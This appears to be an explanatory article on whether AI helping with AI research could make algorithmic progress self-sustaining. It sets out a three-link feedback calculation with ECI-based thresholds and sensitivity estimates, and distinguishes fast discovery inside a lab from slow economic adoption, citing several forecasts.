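The effect on most firms has been even smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

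Slow adoption does not rule out a software intelligence explosion, which could take place inside a single company. That company would need to adopt only its own software, which its staff would understand and want to use. But slow adoption is a good reason not to assume that rapid progress in a laboratory would change the wider economy equally fast.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Forethought's scenario begins once AI can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial help from AI is enough to accelerate progress without more staff or chips. They multiply the strengths of the three links in the loop, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

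The first link is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the paper sets this link at 1. The third link is how much a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The paper estimates it at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

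The middle link is how much a better model helps its developers do research, and almost nobody has measured it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how strong it would have to be:

1 × middle link × 6.5 > 1, so the middle link must exceed 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

One more ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's researchers would have had to get about 15% more done with the newer model.

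To estimate the actual figure, the team looked at the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that gives:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

Each point raises research productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold. If algorithms became three times as efficient, the extra seven points would make research about 1.85 times as productive. Productivity would have to triple to keep progress steady, so progress would slow unless the company added people or chips.

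The team calls the calculation very rough, and the result changes with the first link. The table keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year but uses other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite for algorithms:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Productivity gain needed for each ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small training runs) | 42% |
| 3 times (the team's choice) | 15% |
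| 10 times (including training after the first stage) | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% a point would already be enough. But the 9% is uncertain, because it assumes a fourfold gain that comes from staff judging their own work. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only 4% a point. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, so the recent rate could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the rate would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

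AI's help appears to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so soon.

Even then, the acceleration might be brief, because AI may be able to improve only part of a training run. If that part uses half the compute, progress would stall at a twofold gain until AI learned to improve the rest.

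### Discovery, copying and economic effect

A forecaster who expects an intelligence explosion and a critic who says that firms adopt software slowly could both be right, because the forecast is about discovery and the criticism is about economic effect.

A company's AI might find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute. The company's chips would limit the experiments needed to find this method, but the company could then use it in its next training run. Rivals would have to learn the method or discover it themselves, but open models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average in early 2026. Customers might benefit from lower prices almost at once, while the larger economic effects would have to wait until firms reorganised their work.

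Eth and Davidson mainly make a claim about discovery. They assume that copying within the company is easy, and they give no timetable for the wider economy. Gundlach and colleagues and Wen and colleagues also study discovery, and their results would matter just as much if copying were free and every firm adopted new software overnight. Brooks discusses how long research takes, but his periods of 20 and 50 years begin after the discovery, when a working product exists.

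Forecasts can seem to conflict for the same reason. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a survey about whether AI progress, measured by the combined growth of compute and algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave it 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Clark's forecast is about automation rather than speed, and an AI that can build its successor won't necessarily do so faster than people and AI working together.

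Discovery may also speed up only in certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI may improve fastest at tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A company's models could then improve at AI research every month without getting much better at running a hospital ward.

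Over several years, though, slow adoption could also slow discovery. AI companies pay for chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect more revenue later. If customers take longer to find uses for new models, the companies can buy fewer chips and run fewer experiments. Local opposition to data centres could have a similar effect. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.
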